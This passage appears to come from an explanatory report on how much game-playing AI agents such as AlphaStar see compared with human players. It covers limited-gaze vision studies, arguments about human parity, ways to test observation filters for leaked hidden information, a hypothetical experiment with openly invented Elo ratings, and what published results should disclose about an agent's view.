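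Looking at only a few regions of the screen reduced the computation STAR-RT needed and helped it keep up with the game. It took about 12 milliseconds per frame, while the only full implementation of its underlying attention model took a second to process one small image.

### What a limited gaze does to performance

Kotseruba and Tsotsos could not compare their program with a version that saw everything sharply, because removing any part stopped it from playing. Studies of trained agents allow that comparison. *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (2022) hides everything outside a movable window, and agents trained this way generally did much worse than agents that saw the whole screen. In BeamRider, a space shooter, they did no better than an agent that acts at random. An agent that watches its own ship cannot see the enemy ships, only their bullets, so it has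 less time to dodge.

A blank area outside the window is more restrictive than human vision, since people can still see movement and large shapes at the edge of their sight. *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (2023) tests agents in 26 Atari games with a sharp square window 20, 30 or 50 pixels wide, with or without a coarse 20-by-20 picture of the surroundings. These windows cover about 6%, 13% and 35% of the 84-by-84 screen common in Atari research.

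Agents can learn to direct such a window, at least in simple games. In *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games*, Gilmour and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to choose both where to look and how to move in Pong, and found that a fairly simple network was enough. But Pong has only one ball and two paddles, so this is weak evidence that an agent could do the same in a fight with 60 units.

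A sharp centre can also help an agent. *Psychlab* (2018) tested this with an agent playing first-person laser tag. It rendered the game at 168 by 168 pixels, then shrank each image to the agent's usual 84 by 84, keeping more detail in the middle. With the same number of pixels as before, the agent did better on all eight tasks, because the middle is where a player aims.

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports the opposite result in a robotics experiment, where blurring everything except the predicted point of gaze lowered a robot's success rate from 85.9% to 78.5%. The blur only removed detail. A test of how much human-like sight reduces an agent's performance should therefore use an agent that receives the full-resolution picture as its baseline, because an agent that receives a uniformly coarse picture is a weak one.

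Comparing eye movements can help check whether a simulated eye resembles a real one. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a sharp centre and a blurred surround to understand scenes. It came to look at pictures much as people do, and the match got worse when its peripheral vision was better or worse than a human's. Game designers could use the same check to set the amount of blur. A good match would not prove, however, that the agent takes in no more from each look than a person does.

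### Is complete parity the right goal?

Each constraint leaves some difference for the next one to remove, but Canaan and colleagues argue that this process cannot achieve complete fairness. They list seven dimensions on which an agent and a person can differ: input, output, experience of the game, knowledge compiled by others (such as books of chess openings), computing power, psychology and common sense. Equality on all seven would require a system "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human", with a human's history.

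Matching an agent's input to a human player's is hard. An agent that plays from pixels still lacks the blind spot of a human eye, and one with a simulated eye would still lack the everyday knowledge that fire is dangerous. Canaan and colleagues conclude that success in a single game cannot establish human-level intelligence.

That conclusion is convincing, but partial parity can still be useful. To find out whether AlphaStar's strength depends on reading exact health values, a researcher has to equalise only those values. Canaan and colleagues themselves accept that unequal contests can be valuable. They also cite a more practical standard from robot football, whose rules should preserve "the essence of the game" so that, if the robots win, most people would agree that they won at football.

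Choi's thesis supports a similar standard on research grounds, treating fairness as a proxy for working on the correct problems. People find a game interesting because of the difficulties it poses, and an interface that removes those difficulties can unintentionally change the problem. For example, an agent that sees every front at once never has to learn how to divide its attention. Choi also warns that expert-crafted observations can improve performance but tie a method to one game.

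Choi wants an interface to be human-like, expressive enough to capture the game's complexity, and suitable for deep learning. These aims can conflict. A simulated eye is more human-like than a list of units but harder to learn from. AlphaStar compromises by using a list with a camera filter. Choi was one of AlphaStar's lead authors and worked on its interface, so his account explains the design well but is not an independent assessment of it.

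Liu prefers to state which version of the problem an agent has solved, and proposes four levels.

| Level | Interface | Camera | Effective actions per minute | Control accuracy | Uses of human data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw | Virtual | 180 | 100% | 3 | AlphaStar |
| 2 | Raw | Virtual | 160 | 95% | 2 | An imagined successor |
| 3 | Human-style | Real | 140 | 90% | 1 | The challenge DeepMind and Blizzard set in 2017 |
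| 4 | Human-style | Real | 120 | 85% | 0 | Liu's final goal |

The levels make it harder to mistake a solution to an easier problem for a solution to the original one. But several settings change at every level. The view changes only between levels 2 and 3, where actions also get slower and the agent loses human data, so if an agent got weaker at that step, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

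Liu argues for making the agent mechanically weaker than people because nobody can match human limits exactly. If the agent's limits are clearly stricter than a human's and it still wins, superior mechanics cannot explain the win. The same reasoning applies to observation. A designer could give the agent a smaller camera view than a human's and twice the human reading error. A win would then be strong evidence of better decisions, although a loss would prove little.

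Others see no need to restrict the agent's view when vision is not being tested. In Go, for example, a person placed AlphaGo's stones and entered its opponent's moves. Canaan and colleagues argue that a camera and a robotic arm would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player. They add that a real-world application may need access to more information than people can process.

This argument is a good defence of using structured data in research on planning, but a weaker defence of a claim to have beaten people at StarCraft II. A Go player sees the whole position at a glance, so giving the machine the position directly skips almost no work, whereas a StarCraft player spends much of their time gathering information.

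### Checking the view before measuring its effect

A designer can check an observation filter without training an agent. To test for equal information, she saves a game, changes one fact that no human player could find out, such as the number of Marines inside an enemy Medivac, and compares what the agent receives in the two versions. Any difference means the filter leaks hidden information. She should also compare the lists of actions available to the agent, since these can reveal hidden facts too.

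To test whether an agent needs as much effort as a human to get information, a researcher can change something that a human could learn only by looking, such as the health of a Marine outside the camera view. The agent's observation should stay the same until the agent moves its camera. AlphaStar would fail this test for its own Marines but pass it for the enemy's. To test whether the agent makes errors similar to people's, the researcher can have both judge the same scenes and compare the spread of their mistakes.

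### A two-by-two experiment

These checks show whether two views differ, but not how much the difference affects play. To measure that, researchers could train four kinds of agent that differ only in their view and action cap. DeepMind tested AlphaStar's camera and action cap separately, but nobody appears to have published the full design for a game like StarCraft II. The ratings below are invented.

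| | No action cap | Action cap |
|---|---|---|
| Structured view | 1,900 | 1,700 |
| Human-like view | 1,650 | 1,500 |
| Gap due to the view | 250 | 200 |

The Elo formula converts a rating gap d into the stronger agent's expected score, which equals its win rate if there are no draws:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Without a cap, the gap of 250 points gives the agent with the structured view an 81% win rate against the one with the human-like view. With the cap, the calculation is

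E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 76%

In this example, the structured agent loses 200 points under the cap, so the cap is a real handicap. The agent still wins three quarters of its games against an opponent with the same training and the same cap. If caps removed the advantage of a better view, the gap in the right-hand column would be close to zero. That gap could also be larger than the one in the left-hand column, as in the earlier example, where knowing which Marines to save mattered most when orders were scarce.

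The agent's view could also determine who wins a match against people. A professional rated 1,600 on the same scale would lose 64% of her games to the capped agent with the structured view but win 64% against the one with the human-like view.

The hardest part is making sure that the agents differ only in what they observe. If one receives a list of game values and the other a picture, the second may be weaker because pictures are harder to learn from. Both should therefore use the same network and list format, with some values left out, blurred or delayed for the agent with the human-like view. Researchers should also track the performance gap between the agents during training. If it keeps shrinking, part of it is probably due to slow learning.

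As in DeepMind's camera test, the gap would combine the effect of having less information with the burden of moving the camera. A fifth kind of agent, which has the human-like view but can move the camera without that burden, would separate the two effects.

If the true gap between the two capped agents is 200 points, about 400 games would give an estimate between roughly 160 and 240. But one agent may have had a lucky training run, which more games between the same agents cannot reveal. Checking for this with five training runs for each of the four kinds of agent would require 20 runs. Liu puts AlphaStar's training at 44 days on 4,200 processor cores and 256 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, so 20 full runs, one after another, would take almost two and a half years on that hardware. A smaller game, or the simplified setting that DeepMind used to test its action caps, would be more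 practical.

### Giving people the agent's information

The reverse experiment leaves the agent unchanged and improves the human player's view. An overlay could show every visible unit's health, mark targets that a spell would kill, and display distant fights in separate windows. Each player would play some games with the overlay and some without, in random order, against the same agent. Nobody appears to have published such a study for StarCraft II or Dota 2.

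If the overlay raised the players' win rate from 40% to 50%, that would be a gain of about 70 Elo points. Detecting a change of that size reliably would take nearly 400 games in each condition, or about 20 per condition for each of 20 players. The players would also need to practise with the overlay first.

A positive result would show that people lose games for lack of this information. A null result would be harder to interpret, because a person still has to read the overlay. Sixty printed numbers may distract the player more than they help, while the agent takes in all 60 at once. The experiment would therefore probably underestimate how much the information helps an agent.

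A more helpful overlay would do some of the player's thinking for her, for example by highlighting the Marine that should retreat instead of only printing each Marine's health. Canaan and colleagues imagine the extreme case, in which the human's aid selects every move and the same algorithm plays on both sides. To separate the effect of advice from that of information, an experiment could give one group only the health numbers and another group the highlights as well.

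### What a published result should disclose

Published accounts have not always made clear what an agent could see. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar used the "raw interface". The public version of PySC2 did not yet include raw actions, and Liu writes that some people took the phrase to mean the original, human-style interface. Another agent, SCC, beat professional StarCraft II players in 2020. According to Liu, its paper doesn't mention a camera, so Liu had to infer from videos that SCC didn't use one.

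*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) proposes that every report describe the problem, the complexity of the solution and how performance was measured. The problem description should cover how the game presents its state to the agent, any additional resources such as human replays, and constraints such as a maximum response time. Volz and Naujoks deliberately keep the guidelines general. The list below is one possible way to apply them to observation, and it adds some details that the guidelines don't specifically mention.

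| What to disclose | Example from AlphaStar or OpenAI Five |
|---|---|
| Each field and its precision | AlphaStar receives exact health values |
| What the view hides | AlphaStar's camera hides the health of distant enemies but not of its own units |
| Timing | AlphaStar observes every 370 milliseconds on average and acts about 110 milliseconds later |
| The price of looking | Moving AlphaStar's camera uses one action |
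| Values and filters computed for the agent | OpenAI Five receives distances and a list of available actions |
| Information used only in training | AlphaStar's value function received the opponent's observations |
| Human data | AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 recorded games |

Volz and Naujoks also ask for details of the opponents, the computing used and the statistical significance of the results, along with baselines such as a random agent and some human players. A study that compares an agent with people should describe the human players just as carefully, including whether they had sound, how large their screens were and how much they had practised against the agent. Releasing replays that record both sides' camera movements would let other researchers check how each side used its view.
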